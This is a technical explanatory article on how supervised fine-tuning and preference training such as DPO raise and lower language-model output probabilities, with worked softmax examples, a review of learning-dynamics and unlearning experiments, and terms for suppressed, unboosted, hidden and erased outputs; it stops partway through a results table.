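# What fine-tuning suppresses and what it leaves unboosted in language models

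## How fine-tuning moves probability, and what counts as suppression

Developers first train a large language model on an enormous body of text to predict what comes next. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Fine-tuning is the shorter training that follows, and it makes the model produce particular kinds of output, such as polite answers to questions and refusals of some requests. The probabilities of all possible outputs add up to one, so raising some of them lowers others.

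It is hard to establish what fine-tuning does to the other outputs. It may push them down, or leave them alone while something else rises above them. If an output depended on a skill or a fact, training may also have blocked the model's usual way of reaching that skill or fact, or destroyed it. Suppose a base model gives the correct boiling point of a solvent in thirty samples out of a hundred, but never does after fine-tuning on customer-service replies. A score of zero is consistent with all of these explanations. Distinguishing them requires further tests, such as rewording the prompt or training the model on twenty more examples, to see whether the answer comes back. The difference matters both to developers who want to remove a dangerous answer and to those who want to preserve a skill.

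### Tokens, logits and log-probability

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are often smaller than words. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) gives the example of "jumps", which may break into "jump" and "s". The vocabulary is fixed, at 32,000 tokens in that paper's illustration, and at each position in a text the model gives every token in it a raw score, called a logit. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. It raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the sum of the results:

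pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i and pᵢ is its probability. The probability of a longer text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditioned on the tokens before it. For example, the probability of "jumps" given "The quick brown fox" is multiplied by the probability of "over" given "The quick brown fox jumps". A text of a hundred tokens, each with probability one half, has a probability of only about 10⁻³⁰. To avoid such small numbers, researchers add the natural logarithms of the token probabilities. The sum is the text's log-probability, which is −69.3 in this case.

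An experimenter can measure the probability a model assigns to a text by feeding the text in and reading off the probability of each token, without having the model generate it. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, used this method during fine-tuning to track the log-probability of a fixed set of answers to each of 500 training prompts: the training answer, paraphrases of it, unrelated sentences, and scrambled words. A fixed set is a compromise, since a vocabulary of V tokens allows Vᴸ different answers of length L, too many to track.

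Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same training procedure that produced the base model, but with different data. The developer collects prompts with example answers, and training adjusts the model's weights to raise each answer's log-probability. Unlike preference training, which uses pairs of better and worse answers, SFT has no term for bad answers in its objective. Any decrease in an answer's probability is therefore a by-product of raising the probability of the examples.

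### One training step

The by-product follows from a short calculation. At a single position, the quantity that SFT tries to reduce is −log pₜ, where t is the token that comes next in the example answer. Substituting the softmax formula turns this into −zₜ + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). Differentiating with respect to the target's own logit gives pₜ − 1, and with respect to any other logit gives pᵢ. Training moves against the gradient, so a step of size η has this effect:

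- the target's logit rises by η(1 − pₜ);
- every other token's logit falls by ηpᵢ.

*A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (Xie, Ban and colleagues, 2026) expresses the same result by writing the gradient as the model's prediction minus a target distribution, which in SFT has probability one on the example token and zero everywhere else. *ProFit* (2026) shows that the length of the gradient is at least 1 − pₜ, so training pushes hardest where the model gave the example token a low probability and hardly at all where it already predicted it. Every logit receives some gradient. *SRFT* (2025) reports that on mathematical reasoning SFT changed probabilities broadly across the vocabulary, whereas reinforcement learning mostly changed the probabilities of tokens the model had been unsure about.

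The formula doesn't depend on whether a rival token is wrong. Xie and colleagues object to SFT because a prompt can usually be answered well in several ways, yet SFT pushes down the first word of a good paraphrase as much as the first word of a mistake with the same probability.

Two invented examples show how uneven the push is. Both treat each logit as a free parameter that can move independently, and both use a step size of 1. In the first, the model initially gives a higher probability to an answer other than the training answer.

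| Token | Probability before | Change in logit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.20 | +0.80 | 0.456 |
| First rival | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.311 |
| Second rival | 0.29 | −0.29 | 0.222 |
| Rare token | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.0102 |

The target token's probability more than doubles, and all of that gain comes from the two strong competing tokens. The rare token's probability rises very slightly, even though its logit falls. In the second case, the training answer is already the most likely one.

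| Token | Probability before | Change in logit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.90 | +0.10 | 0.915 |
| Rival | 0.09 | −0.09 | 0.076 |
| Rare token | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.0091 |

Now the rare token loses about 9% of its probability, even though its logit moved by the same 0.01 as in the first case. The difference comes from the sum in the softmax denominator. The change in a token's log-probability is the change in its own logit minus the change in the logarithm of that sum. In the first case the sum shrank by 2.5%, because the big rivals fell by more than the target rose, and every token whose logit barely moved gained a little probability. In the second case the sum grew by 8.7%. On the log scale, that growth caused around nine tenths of the rare token's loss, and the change in its own logit caused the other tenth. For the rival with 0.09, the two contributions are about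 equal.

For small steps, a token other than the target gains probability exactly when the sum of all the squared probabilities exceeds the target's probability plus the token's own. This can never happen once the target's probability has reached one half. An unlikely output may therefore gain probability at the start of training, as the model shifts away from the output it used to favour, and then lose it as the training answer takes over, even though its logit barely changes in either phase. In the first case, a second step raises the target to 0.654 and lowers the rare token to 0.0084, while the rare token's logit has fallen by only 0.02 over the two steps. Ren attributes to normalisation a general downward pressure on every answer except the trained one. This describes most of a training run well, but not the opening steps when another token is still much more likely than the target.

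### From free logits to real networks

In an actual model, the logits cannot move independently, because a final layer, the LM head, computes them all from one internal vector that is much shorter than the list of logits. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) calculates that more than 95% of the logit gradient's length is lost on the way back through this layer, so the rest of the network receives only a compressed version of the push described above. *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?* (2026) argues that the missing part is not destroyed, because it still updates the LM head itself. Removing it from that update raised validation loss from 2.26 to 2.89 in a small-scale test. On either account, the formula gives the push at the logits, but how far each logit moves depends on the weights. Those weights also serve every other prompt, so one training example can change the answers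 to questions it never mentioned.

Many fine-tuning experiments restrict the weights further with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a large weight matrix W, adds the product of two thin matrices A and B to it, and trains only A and B. If W is m by n, then A is m by r and B is r by n, where the rank r is much smaller than m and n (*A Unified Study of LoRA Variants*, 2026). If m and n are 4,096 and r is 16, A and B together contain 131,072 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W.

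LoRA trains far fewer parameters than full fine-tuning, but whether it performs as well is debatable. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) reviews the comparisons. Hu and colleagues, who introduced LoRA, matched or beat full fine-tuning on the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 with ten thousand times fewer trained parameters, but later work on Llama-2-7B, a much smaller open model, found that adapters of rank 16 and 64 did worse than full fine-tuning. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* cites a finding more relevant to suppression, that LoRA shifts token probabilities less than full fine-tuning does during instruction tuning. A behaviour may therefore survive a LoRA run only because the probabilities shifted less. Learning rate also matters. In experiments on GPT-2, *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) found that full fine-tuning at a lower learning rate also forgets less, and that some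 fully fine-tuned checkpoint always beat LoRA on learning and forgetting together.

### Down compared with what

A fall in an output's logit does not by itself show that training suppressed the output, because logits have no zero point and are meaningful only relative to one another. Adding 5 to every logit at a position multiplies the softmax's numerator and denominator by the same factor, so every probability stays the same. The odds between two outputs, pᵢ/pⱼ, equal exp(zᵢ − zⱼ) because the softmax denominator cancels, so they depend only on the difference between the two logits.

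The same update can therefore appear to suppress a token, boost it or leave it almost unchanged, depending on which token it is compared with. Against the target, the odds of the rare token in the first table fell by more than half, from 1 in 20 to about 1 in 45. Against the first rival, they rose by 63%, from 1 in 50 to about 1 in 31. Against a token with a probability near zero, whose logit the step hardly changes, they fell by 1%.

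Only the third comparison shows whether an output was suppressed, because it measures that output against one the training did not concern. By that standard, SFT left the rare token alone and suppressed the first rival, whose odds against the same outside token fell by 39%. So SFT can suppress an output without an example of what to avoid, provided the model was likely to produce that output in the same place as the training answer.

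For whole answers, the experimenter does the same with log-probabilities, subtracting the reference text's log-probability from that of the text of interest, before and after training. Choosing the reference takes some judgement. It should be about as natural a reply as the text of interest, and neither in the training data nor close to it.

*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) shows that whether old facts look lost can depend on which answers the correct ones are compared with. The researchers trained a small network to associate keys with answers, then trained it on new associations whose answers all lay in one half of the vocabulary. Accuracy on the old facts with answers in the other half fell to near zero, because the new answers now outranked the correct ones. But even at the lowest point, most of those facts still had their correct answer ranked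 first among the answers in their own half, which the accuracy score doesn't show.

### Openings and continuations

The multiplication rule for tokens also allows an answer to be cut in two at any point:

P(answer) = P(opening) × P(rest, given the opening)

This identity holds for every model. It is useful because the first few tokens of an answer largely determine what kind of answer it will be, and fine-tuning may change one factor without the other. Say a model begins a reply with a certain compliant phrase 40% of the time, and fine-tuning cuts that to 0.04%. The log-probability of any full answer with that beginning drops by 6.9 (the natural logarithm of a thousand), and ordinary sampling will almost never produce one. If the second factor hasn't changed, an experimenter who writes the phrase into the reply and lets the model continue will get the same continuations as before. Suppose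 instead that the opening keeps its 40% and the rest of the answer becomes a thousand times less likely to follow it. The total drop is again 6.9, but supplying the opening no longer recovers the original continuation.

Any report of a whole answer's log-probability therefore has to include the log-probability of each token. Supplying the opening and measuring how the model continues directly tests the second factor, the probability of the rest of the answer given that opening. How often the model produces the opening unaided is also worth reporting, because a model that can continue an opening may rarely produce it.

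### Four terms

The distinctions so far fit into four words.

| Term | Meaning | Measurement that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Unboosted | The output's own score barely moves; it loses probability, if at all, because other outputs gained | Log-probability of the fixed text falls, while its odds against an unrelated reference stay about the same |
| Suppressed | The training pushes the output down, so that its odds fall even against outputs the training did not concern | Odds against the unrelated reference fall |
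| Hidden | The model still stores the skill or fact but no longer reaches it in the usual context | Behaviour returns after a supplied opening or a different prompt, or relearning is cheap |
| Erased | Restoring the skill or fact costs about as much as teaching it to a model that never had it | Relearning cost, compared with that of such a model |

The first two words describe what happened to an output's probability, and the last two describe what is left of the ability behind it. These can overlap. A suppressed answer may express a hidden fact that the model could still use elsewhere, and an answer can become rare only because training didn't boost it, while the knowledge behind it decays for some other reason. The border between hidden and erased isn't sharp either, since a skill that takes half as long to restore as to teach is partly erased.

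There is direct evidence that a model's outputs and its internal representations can change separately during fine-tuning. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) describes models fine-tuned on artificial text from which the experimenters had deleted some of the generating rules. In one version of the training, the loss stopped acting on any token more than 8 nats below the most likely one, or about three thousand times less likely. The models' use of the deleted rules then levelled off at a small value. But a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, had the same accuracy curve as under ordinary training. The internal representations kept changing slowly, at the same pace whether or not the loss still acted on outputs that were already rare.

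Different measurements of the same fact can also disagree. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) reports an experiment that trained facts into a model one after another and tracked the log-probability of a standard sentence stating each fact. For some facts, the model stopped answering any test question correctly. Among these, facts taught by repeating a statement kept about 69% of the log-probability gain from their original training, and when the model answered wrongly, it mostly gave the newest fact instead. This suggests that newer facts outcompeted the old ones rather than erasing them. However, a sentence's log-probability adds up over all its tokens, so part of the remaining 69% may reflect the sentence's phrasing rather than the fact. Comparing the true sentence with the same sentence carrying a false answer would isolate the fact, again by measuring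 odds against a reference.

### Relearning tests

Prompting cannot establish that a behaviour is gone, because an untried prompt might still elicit it. A relearning test goes further by briefly retraining the model to see how easily the behaviour returns. Most work on this method comes from research on unlearning, the attempt to make a model behave as if it had never seen certain data. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) limits the retraining to as much data as the model had been made to forget. On Yi-6B, an open model, accuracy on the targeted material was 78.9% before unlearning. All six of the paper's main unlearning methods lowered it, and one pass of fine-tuning on the same material restored it to about 77% for two of them.

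That is suggestive, but fine-tuning on the material would teach it to any model to some extent, so the test needs a control that never had the material. *UNO* (2025) compares unlearned image generators with ones retrained from scratch without the data, giving each twenty examples and fifty training steps. On photographs of faces, every unlearned model recovered the forgotten attribute more readily than the control did, which suggests they still stored something about it. On handwritten digits, the unlearned models recovered less than the control. A model that is harder to teach than one that never saw the data is presumably still actively suppressing it, so slow relearning alone doesn't prove clean removal.

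The choice of retraining data also matters. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) edited a model to stop it completing a secret string. Training on the secret restored it within one to three steps, depending on the edit, while the unedited model took two. Fifty steps of training on related background text that omitted the secret did not restore it. Its probability stayed below 0.0026, compared with below 0.016 in a randomly initialised control. Someone who ran only the second test would have concluded that the secret was erased. Xu and colleagues found a similar but milder pattern, in which the forgotten data worked fastest and unrelated data worked more slowly.

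Some researchers draw the line between hidden and erased differently. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) counts an ability as concealed if a prompt, password or trigger can recover it without changing the weights, and as erased otherwise. By this definition, two common unlearning methods, RMU and NPO, erase knowledge, although the paper acknowledges that light fine-tuning can bring some of it back. The paper's own readout of the models' knowledge supports the definition, since it also fell to the level of items the models had never known. Still, the two definitions classify some real models differently. Xu and colleagues describe unlearning that damaged a model so widely that prompting, jailbreaks and worked examples all failed to recover the lost material, but brief retraining restored it. Recovery by prompt may be the right test for a model that the public can reach only through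 a chat window. Once the weights are public, anyone can fine-tune them, so it is safer to measure how much retraining it takes to recover the knowledge.

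## Answers like and unlike the training answer

The single-step calculation covers only tokens that compete at one position. It doesn't show what happens to whole answers that weren't in the SFT data, such as a good paraphrase of the training answer or a sensible reply to another question. Ren and Sutherland (2024) recorded this most directly in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*. They fine-tuned small models on ordinary prompts and answers, and repeatedly measured the probability of fourteen kinds of text as replies to the same prompts. They also derived a formula for how training on one example changes the prediction on another, and used it to explain how the measured probabilities changed. The changes were similar across models, but parts of the explanation don't follow from the formula.

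### One update in three factors

Suppose a model takes one training step on a prompt and its answer. That step also changes the model's predictions in other texts, which may follow the same prompt or a different one. For small steps, the change in log-probability at a position in another text is

Δ log π ≈ −η · A · K · G

Here π stands for the model's probabilities at that position and η for the learning rate. The product is easiest to read from right to left.

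G is the gap between prediction and target at the training position, which is the gradient from the single-step calculation. Because of the minus sign in front of it, G pushes the training token up and the other tokens down.

K converts that push into a change in the other text's logits. It is built from two tables, each listing the derivative of every logit with respect to every weight, the first at the training position and the second at the other position. Multiplying the second table by the transpose of the first gives K. Its entry in row i and column j is how much logit i in the other text moves when training pushes logit j. The entries are large when the logits at the two positions depend on the weights in similar ways, and if K is zero, the step doesn't change the other text's logits. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, K has about a billion entries, so Ren and Sutherland mostly discuss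 its overall size (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), which they treat as a model-based measure of how similar two examples are.

A converts changes in logits into changes in log-probability. To account for the softmax denominator, it subtracts the average logit change, weighted by the current probabilities in the other text, from each token's change.

The formula comes from applying the chain rule and dropping terms that grow with the square of the learning rate. If the other position is the training position and K is the identity matrix, the formula reduces to the free-logit step of the previous section. But the steps in that section's tables are too big for the formula to be accurate. In the first table, it predicts a rise of 0.16 in the rare token's log-probability, when the true rise was under 0.02.

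Ren and Sutherland illustrate the formula with a small network that recognises handwritten digits. A training step on an image of a 4 raises the probability of the label "4" for other images of 4s. It also raises that probability somewhat for images of 9s, which look similar, and hardly at all for images of 0s. Over many steps the effect accumulates, and the network gives images of 4s a noticeable probability of being 9s. Ren adds that the pattern fades toward the end of training.

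Each token in a language model's answer has its own gap. During training, the model predicts every token from the true tokens before it, so the effect on a token in another text is a sum over all the tokens of the training answer. K then compares whole contexts (the prompt plus the answer so far), so the formula can be used to study how learning one answer to a prompt affects a different answer to the same prompt. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on needless refusals, avoids the sum by applying the formula only to the first token of the reply.

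### The fourteen kinds of answer

Ren and Sutherland drew 5,000 random examples each from Anthropic-HH and UltraFeedback and used them in separate runs. Both are public collections of prompts with a preferred and a less preferred answer, and SFT used only the preferred one. They trained Pythia models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters and Qwen1.5 models with 0.5 and 1.8 billion. At four examples per update, one pass through the data took 1,250 updates. Every 25 updates, they computed the model's average log-probability for each kind of answer in a fixed set of answers to 500 of the training prompts.

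| Answer | Where it came from | Average log-probability during SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Training answer | Preferred answer in the dataset | Rises throughout |
| Three rewordings of it | One by the base model; two by an OpenAI model, of which one keeps the meaning and one keeps the format | The OpenAI model's versions rise slightly, then fall |
| Less preferred answer | Same dataset | Rises slightly, then falls |
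| Three rewordings of it | Made in the same way | The OpenAI model's versions end up falling about as fast as the base model's own answer |
| Base model's own answer | Generated before fine-tuning | Falls |
| Answer to another training question | Preferred answer to a different prompt in the training set | Rises throughout, more slowly than the training answer |
| Answer to an unseen question | Preferred answer to a prompt in the test set | Rises slightly, then falls |
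| Unrelated English | A random sentence with as many words as the training answer | Rises slightly, then falls, usually sooner |
| Scrambled training answer | The training answer's words in random order | Falls from the start |
| Scrambled unrelated English | A random sentence's words in random order | Falls from the start |

The categories are rough. In the published example, a user wants to get rid of a cigarette smell and the training answer asks what happened. One rewording was meant to keep the format and change the meaning as much as possible, yet it still asks for details about the smell. The same-format rewordings usually had higher probabilities than the same-meaning ones, and Ren and Sutherland suggest that SFT may depend more on format than on meaning. If many of the rewordings resemble the published example, the comparison is weak evidence for that.

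In one run, the training answer's average log-probability rose from about −130 to about −90 within eight passes. The other curves moved much less. On Anthropic-HH, the average for unrelated English varied by no more than about 4 units over the first three passes, and the average for answers to unseen questions by no more than about 10. Ren and Sutherland plot SFT curves side by side for five models, the four Pythia models and the smaller Qwen, and all five show the same trends.

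Fine-tuning eventually lowers the probability of a reworded training answer, even though it is a good reply, but keeps raising the probability of an answer to some other training question, even though it makes no sense as a reply. The similarity of two answers to a model therefore depends on more than whether they suit the prompt. A finding by Zhang and Wu (2024) in *Dissecting Learning and Forgetting in Language Model Finetuning* may help explain this: fine-tuning mostly shifts which topics and styles a model prefers, and learning facts accounts for only a small part of the change in probability.

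### Why rewordings rise and then fall

Ren and Sutherland explain the curves by two opposing effects. Training on an answer pushes up the probability of similar answers, just as training on a 4 pushes up the probability of the label "4" for a 9. But because probabilities add up to one, the training answer's gain also pushes down all other answers. The upward push is stronger early in training. As the training answer becomes more likely, the gap G shrinks and the upward push weakens, until the downward push is stronger and the rewordings start to become less likely. Scrambled text is too unlike the training answer to get any upward push, so its probability falls throughout.

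The formula does not quite support this picture, helpful as it is. Both pressures act through the same product of A, K and G. If G halves and nothing else changes, the upward and downward parts both halve, so a rising answer will rise more slowly but will not start to fall. Similarity, measured by K, works the same way. A very small K would leave the probability of scrambled text nearly unchanged, but it fell steadily.

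An invented example shows how the reversal can happen. An answer can begin with one of four words: the training word, a paraphrase word, the base model's most likely word or an unrelated word. K passes half of any push on either the training word or the paraphrase word to the other. Otherwise the logits move independently. The table gives the changes per unit of step size, for small steps, at the start of training and when the training word has reached a probability of 0.70.

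| Word | Probability at start | Change in logit | Change in log-probability | Probability later | Change in logit | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training word | 0.05 | +0.93 | +1.65 | 0.70 | +0.23 | +0.09 |
| Paraphrase word | 0.05 | +0.43 | +1.15 | 0.14 | +0.01 | −0.13 |
| Old favourite | 0.89 | −0.89 | −0.17 | 0.15 | −0.15 | −0.29 |
| Unrelated word | 0.01 | −0.01 | +0.71 | 0.01 | −0.01 | −0.15 |

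The paraphrase word's probability first climbs from 0.05 to a peak of about 0.17, because the word receives part of the push on the training word and the old favourite's falling logit shrinks the softmax denominator. By the later stage its probability is falling, even though its own logit is still rising slightly. K has not changed, but the training word now holds most of the probability, so each further rise in the training word's logit makes the denominator grow. The push that reaches the paraphrase word has also shrunk until it is barely larger than the direct push down.

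The unrelated word also rises early, like the rare token in the previous section's first table, even though K contributes nothing to its rise. So a slight rise in unrelated English at the start of a real run does not prove that the model treats it as similar to the training answer.

The downward pressure must come from answers competing token by token, rather than as wholes for a total probability of one. A whole answer whose log-probability rises from −130 to −90 goes from a probability of about 10⁻⁵⁶ to about 10⁻³⁹, which takes almost nothing from the others. Answers compete directly at the first token because they all start from the same context. After that the contexts differ, and training on one answer can affect another only through K. Scrambled text probably becomes less likely because training makes fluent continuations more likely even in the middle of a jumble, which leaves less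 probability for the next scrambled word. This explanation requires K to be large enough to matter and to favour the fluent words. Ren acknowledges that most of the analysis uses only the size of K, although K can also change the direction of a push.

Other comparisons give better evidence of an upward pull from similarity. One uses the base model's own answer as a baseline for how fast the model is moving away from its starting point. Rewordings of the training answer fell in probability more slowly than this baseline, while rewordings of the less preferred answer did not. When Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia-1.4B on the less preferred answers instead, rewordings of the preferred answer fell as fast as the baseline, and rewordings of the less preferred one fell slightly more slowly. The texts and prompts were the same in both runs, so the difference must come from which answer the model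 had trained on. The difference was small, and the rewordings still fell in both runs.

The times at which the curves turn downward support the same conclusion. The curve for unrelated English generally begins to fall before the curve for answers to unseen questions. The unrelated sentences are mostly descriptive, such as one about a purple cat dancing under the night sky, while the unseen answers are conversational replies, like the training answers. Ren argues that the general downward pressure should be about the same for both, so the delay must come from a stronger upward pull on the conversational text. But neither kind of text answers the prompt it follows, so the unseen answers could share little more than a conversational tone with the training answers. The turning points also come from smoothed averages, with one point per model, so they support an ordering but not a precise measure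 of similarity.

Ren and Sutherland also repeated the measurements on test-set prompts, where the model had seen neither the prompts nor the answers. The training answer's curve differed most between the seen and unseen sets, then the curve for answers to other questions, then the curves for rewordings. This fits the idea that direct training on a text matters most and that similarity adds a weaker effect, although they compared the curves by eye.

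### Answers borrowed from other questions

When Ren and Sutherland placed the training answer to one question after a different question, its log-probability kept rising. Answers to unseen questions are just as irrelevant to the prompt, but their log-probability fell after a brief rise. The main difference is that the model had trained on the first answer, after its own question. Ren and Sutherland conclude that two things raise this answer's log-probability: training on the answer that belongs to the prompt and, perhaps more strongly, training on the misplaced answer after its own question. Together these effects outweigh the downward pressure for the whole run.

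They propose that this could explain one kind of hallucination, in which a model answers one question with phrases or facts that belong to a different question. In Ren's programming example, a model asked for a function that computes an F1 score with scikit-learn imports a function called "fscore", which does not exist. Forum posts use the word informally when discussing F1 scores, and the model may have carried it over into code. Ren expects such borrowing to be more common when two prompts are on similar topics, and suggests that more explicit prompts might reduce it.

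Ren and Sutherland call this explanation hypothetical, and their measurements do not fully support it. The "fscore" mistake draws on text from the base model's original training, whereas the experiment tracked answers in the fine-tuning set. The average log-probability of the borrowed answers was also still below −100, so the model would essentially never generate a typical one word for word. The explanation requires shorter phrases to become likely enough to appear in generated answers, which the curves do not measure.

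The curve could also rise for the less worrying reason that the model has learned to finish a training answer once it is started, whatever the question. The experimenter feeds in the borrowed answer token by token, so after the first few tokens the model is continuing a text it has trained on. If this is the reason, the opening could remain as unlikely as before, and measuring the log-probabilities of the opening and the rest separately would show that. Sampling answers during training and counting how often they contain material from other training answers would test the link with hallucination directly.

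### Whether the falling answers were suppressed

An answer's curve can fall in this experiment even if SFT did not suppress the answer. Suppose that at each of 30 positions the softmax denominator grows by 10% while the logits of the answer's own tokens stay the same. The answer's probability then falls by a factor of about 17. Any other text of the same length that went through the same change would fall by the same factor, so the odds between the two would stay the same, and the answer is unboosted by the definition used here. An answer twice as long would fall by a factor of about 300, because the denominator would grow at twice as many positions.

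Unrelated English is a reasonable baseline for the rewordings. The published curves do not obviously show the rewordings being pushed down relative to it, and the swap on Pythia-1.4B suggests that training on an answer helps its rewordings slightly. The rewordings look unboosted, with some help from their similarity to the training answer, but too little to keep their probability rising. Confirming this would require subtracting one curve from the other and allowing for differences in length, because the unrelated sentences have the same word count as the training answer but the rewordings may not.

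Comparing the two scrambled texts with each other is fairer than comparing either with unrelated English. The probability of scrambled text falls from the start, while that of unrelated English is still rising, so the odds of scrambled text against unrelated English drop. This drop may not be suppression, because training may be raising unrelated English at that stage, and a scrambled sentence is far less natural than an ordinary one. Both scrambled texts became less probable. If they fell by similar amounts, the training did not single out the scrambled training answer.

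The base model's own answer is the best candidate for real suppression. It consists largely of tokens the model was already likely to produce, and SFT pushes those down hardest when the training answer has a different token. Its log-probability fell faster than that of the reworded training answers. It may also have fallen relative to unrelated English, but checking this requires measuring the gap between two curves that Ren and Sutherland plot in separate panels. Even a clear drop would not mean that the model had lost the ability to write such an answer, since the drop could be mostly in its first few tokens.

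It is uncertain how far the results carry over to larger models. The largest model tested has 2.8 billion parameters, about a sixtieth of GPT-3's size, and the models train on the same 5,000 examples several times, so they have plenty of opportunity to memorise them. The analysis also assumes that K changes slowly, so that examples similar early in training remain similar later. Ren considers this reasonable for fine-tuning but says the approach becomes less certain when training substantially changes a model's internal representations. Ren cautions that higher confidence in a correct answer does not necessarily mean better reasoning or behaviour.

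Finally, every curve is an average over 500 answers, and a long answer can shift the average far more than a short one. The average could rise and then fall because each answer's probability does, or because some answers gain probability early and level off while others lose it slowly throughout. The difference matters because the explanation by two pressures concerns individual answers. Plotting the share of answers still gaining probability at each measurement would help to distinguish the two cases.

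## Answers that people rated worse

Researchers call the less preferred answer in a preference pair the rejected answer. In a small pilot for *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train OPT-350M, a small open model, on the preferred answers in Anthropic-HH. The log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers rose together, and the rejected answers sometimes ended up more likely than the preferred ones.

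Hong and colleagues attribute the rise in rejected answers' likelihood to the SFT loss, which doesn't penalize them. Rejected answers also share their topic, style and format with the preferred ones, so training on the preferred answers makes both more likely. In Ren and Sutherland's longer SFT runs, the likelihood of less preferred answers rose slightly and then fell, so the pilot may have covered only the early phase. The pilot also didn't include unrelated text for comparison, and the likelihood of any conversational English might have risen in the same way.

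Their remedy, ORPO, adds a penalty to the SFT loss. Let P be the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities, and let its odds be P/(1 − P). The extra term is

−λ log σ(log(odds of preferred / odds of rejected))

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). If both answers have P = 0.3, the term is 0.69λ. If the preferred answer rises to 0.4 while the other stays put, the term falls to 0.50λ. Hong and colleagues set λ between 0.1 and 0.25 for their larger models, so the SFT part dominates. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with an older model's, the 2.7-billion-parameter Phi-2 won 71.8% of comparisons after ORPO and 48.4% after SFT. That is a good result for the answers, but it doesn't show where the probability went.

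### The DPO loss

DPO usually follows SFT as a separate stage and pushes down the rejected answer without an SFT term to hold up the preferred one. For a prompt x, a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, the loss is

L = −log σ(β [log π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x) − log π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x)])

Here π is the model in training and π_ref is a frozen copy from before DPO. The constant β is often between 0.03 and 0.1, according to *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025). The quantity in square brackets is the margin, which measures how far the gap between the two log-probabilities has grown since the start. One training step changes the weights θ by

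Δθ = ηβ(1 − a) [∇ log π(y⁺|x) − ∇ log π(y⁻|x)]

with a = σ(β × margin). The gradient of log π(y⁺|x) gives an ordinary SFT step on the preferred answer. The other gradient gives an SFT step on the rejected answer with its sign reversed. The factor 1 − a weakens both as the margin grows, but slowly: with β at 0.1, a margin of 14 still leaves the push at 40% of its initial strength.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two answers. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out that training can therefore minimise it whatever probability the preferred answer has. Suppose both answers start with a log-probability of −100 and end at −112 and −126. The margin has grown from 0 to 14, which counts as success, although the preferred answer has become about 160,000 times less likely.

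### The squeezing effect

Reversing an SFT step at a single position lowers the target token's logit by η(1 − p), where η is the step size and p is the token's probability. Every other token's logit rises by η times its own probability, so the most likely of those other tokens rises the most. In this invented example, η is 1 and training pushes down a token that was already unlikely.

| Token | Probability before | Change in logit | Probability after |
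|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite | 0.60 | +0.60 | 0.683 |
| Second | 0.30 | +0.30 | 0.253 |
| Third | 0.09 | +0.09 | 0.062 |
| Pushed down | 0.01 | −0.99 | 0.002 |

The most likely token gained 0.083 in probability, although the pushed-down token started with only 0.01. Nearly all of the gain came from the second and third tokens, which the step did not target. Their logits rose, but by less than the logarithm of the softmax denominator did, so their probabilities fell. The odds of the second token against an outside token with a probability near zero rose by 35%, so only the pushed-down token is suppressed in the sense used here.

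Ren and Sutherland named this the squeezing effect. Ren reports that one such step in a simple classifier is guaranteed to lower the probability of the pushed-down label and raise that of the likeliest other label. The remaining labels tend to lose probability, though this isn't guaranteed. The tendency is stronger when the distribution is already peaked and when the pushed-down label is already unlikely.

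For small steps, the condition is the reverse of the one for SFT. Another token gains probability exactly when its probability plus that of the pushed-down token exceeds the sum of all tokens' squared probabilities. That sum is 0.458 here, while the probabilities of the second token and the pushed-down token add up to only 0.31. If training pushes down the most likely token instead, every other token gains, because the sum of squares can't exceed the largest probability. The same step size then gives probabilities of 0.439, 0.442, 0.108 and 0.011, a flatter distribution than before.

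DPO, however, always pushes one answer up when it pushes another down. At the first token where the two answers differ, they still share a context, so the side effects on all other tokens cancel. If each logit can change independently, only the two competing tokens' logits move, and the preferred token must gain probability. After that token, the contexts differ and the cancellation weakens. Ren tested this with a toy model that predicts each of 16 tokens from the one before. Training on random sequences as positive examples flattened its predictions, while adding equally strong negative sequences made them more peaked.

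### What falls during DPO

In real language models, Ren found that prolonged DPO lowered the probability of both preferred and rejected answers. The probability of random sentences, which resemble neither, also fell much faster than under SFT at the same learning rate. To find where the probability had gone, Ren fed in the preferred answer and took the model's most likely next token at each position. The resulting string need not be grammatical, but its log-probability rose during DPO. Ren suggests that this growing confidence in the most likely tokens worsens a known failure in which a model keeps repeating the same phrase.

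*Gradient-Gated DPO* (Mouiche and Bahi, 2026) measures the pattern and compares several remedies, using Pythia-410M and 5,000 pairs from Anthropic-HH. IPO and Cal-DPO change the loss to limit how much the margin grows. DPO-Shift weakens the rejected term on the same schedule for all pairs. Extended SFT, proposed by Ren and Sutherland, trains on both answers during SFT so that the rejected one is no longer unlikely when DPO begins. Gate-DPO, the paper's own method, weakens the rejected term separately for each pair, according to how unlikely the rejected answer already is. The table gives changes in log-probability from the start of DPO; the rejected column is the preferred column minus the published margin.

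| Method | Preferred | Rejected | Unrelated | Rejected minus unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −11.90 | −26.35 | −27.55 | +1.20 |
| Extended SFT, then DPO | −12.20 | −21.06 | −20.27 | −0.79 |
| DPO-Shift | −10.60 | −25.41 | −25.07 | −0.34 |
| IPO | −0.95 | −9.43 | −7.82 | −1.61 |
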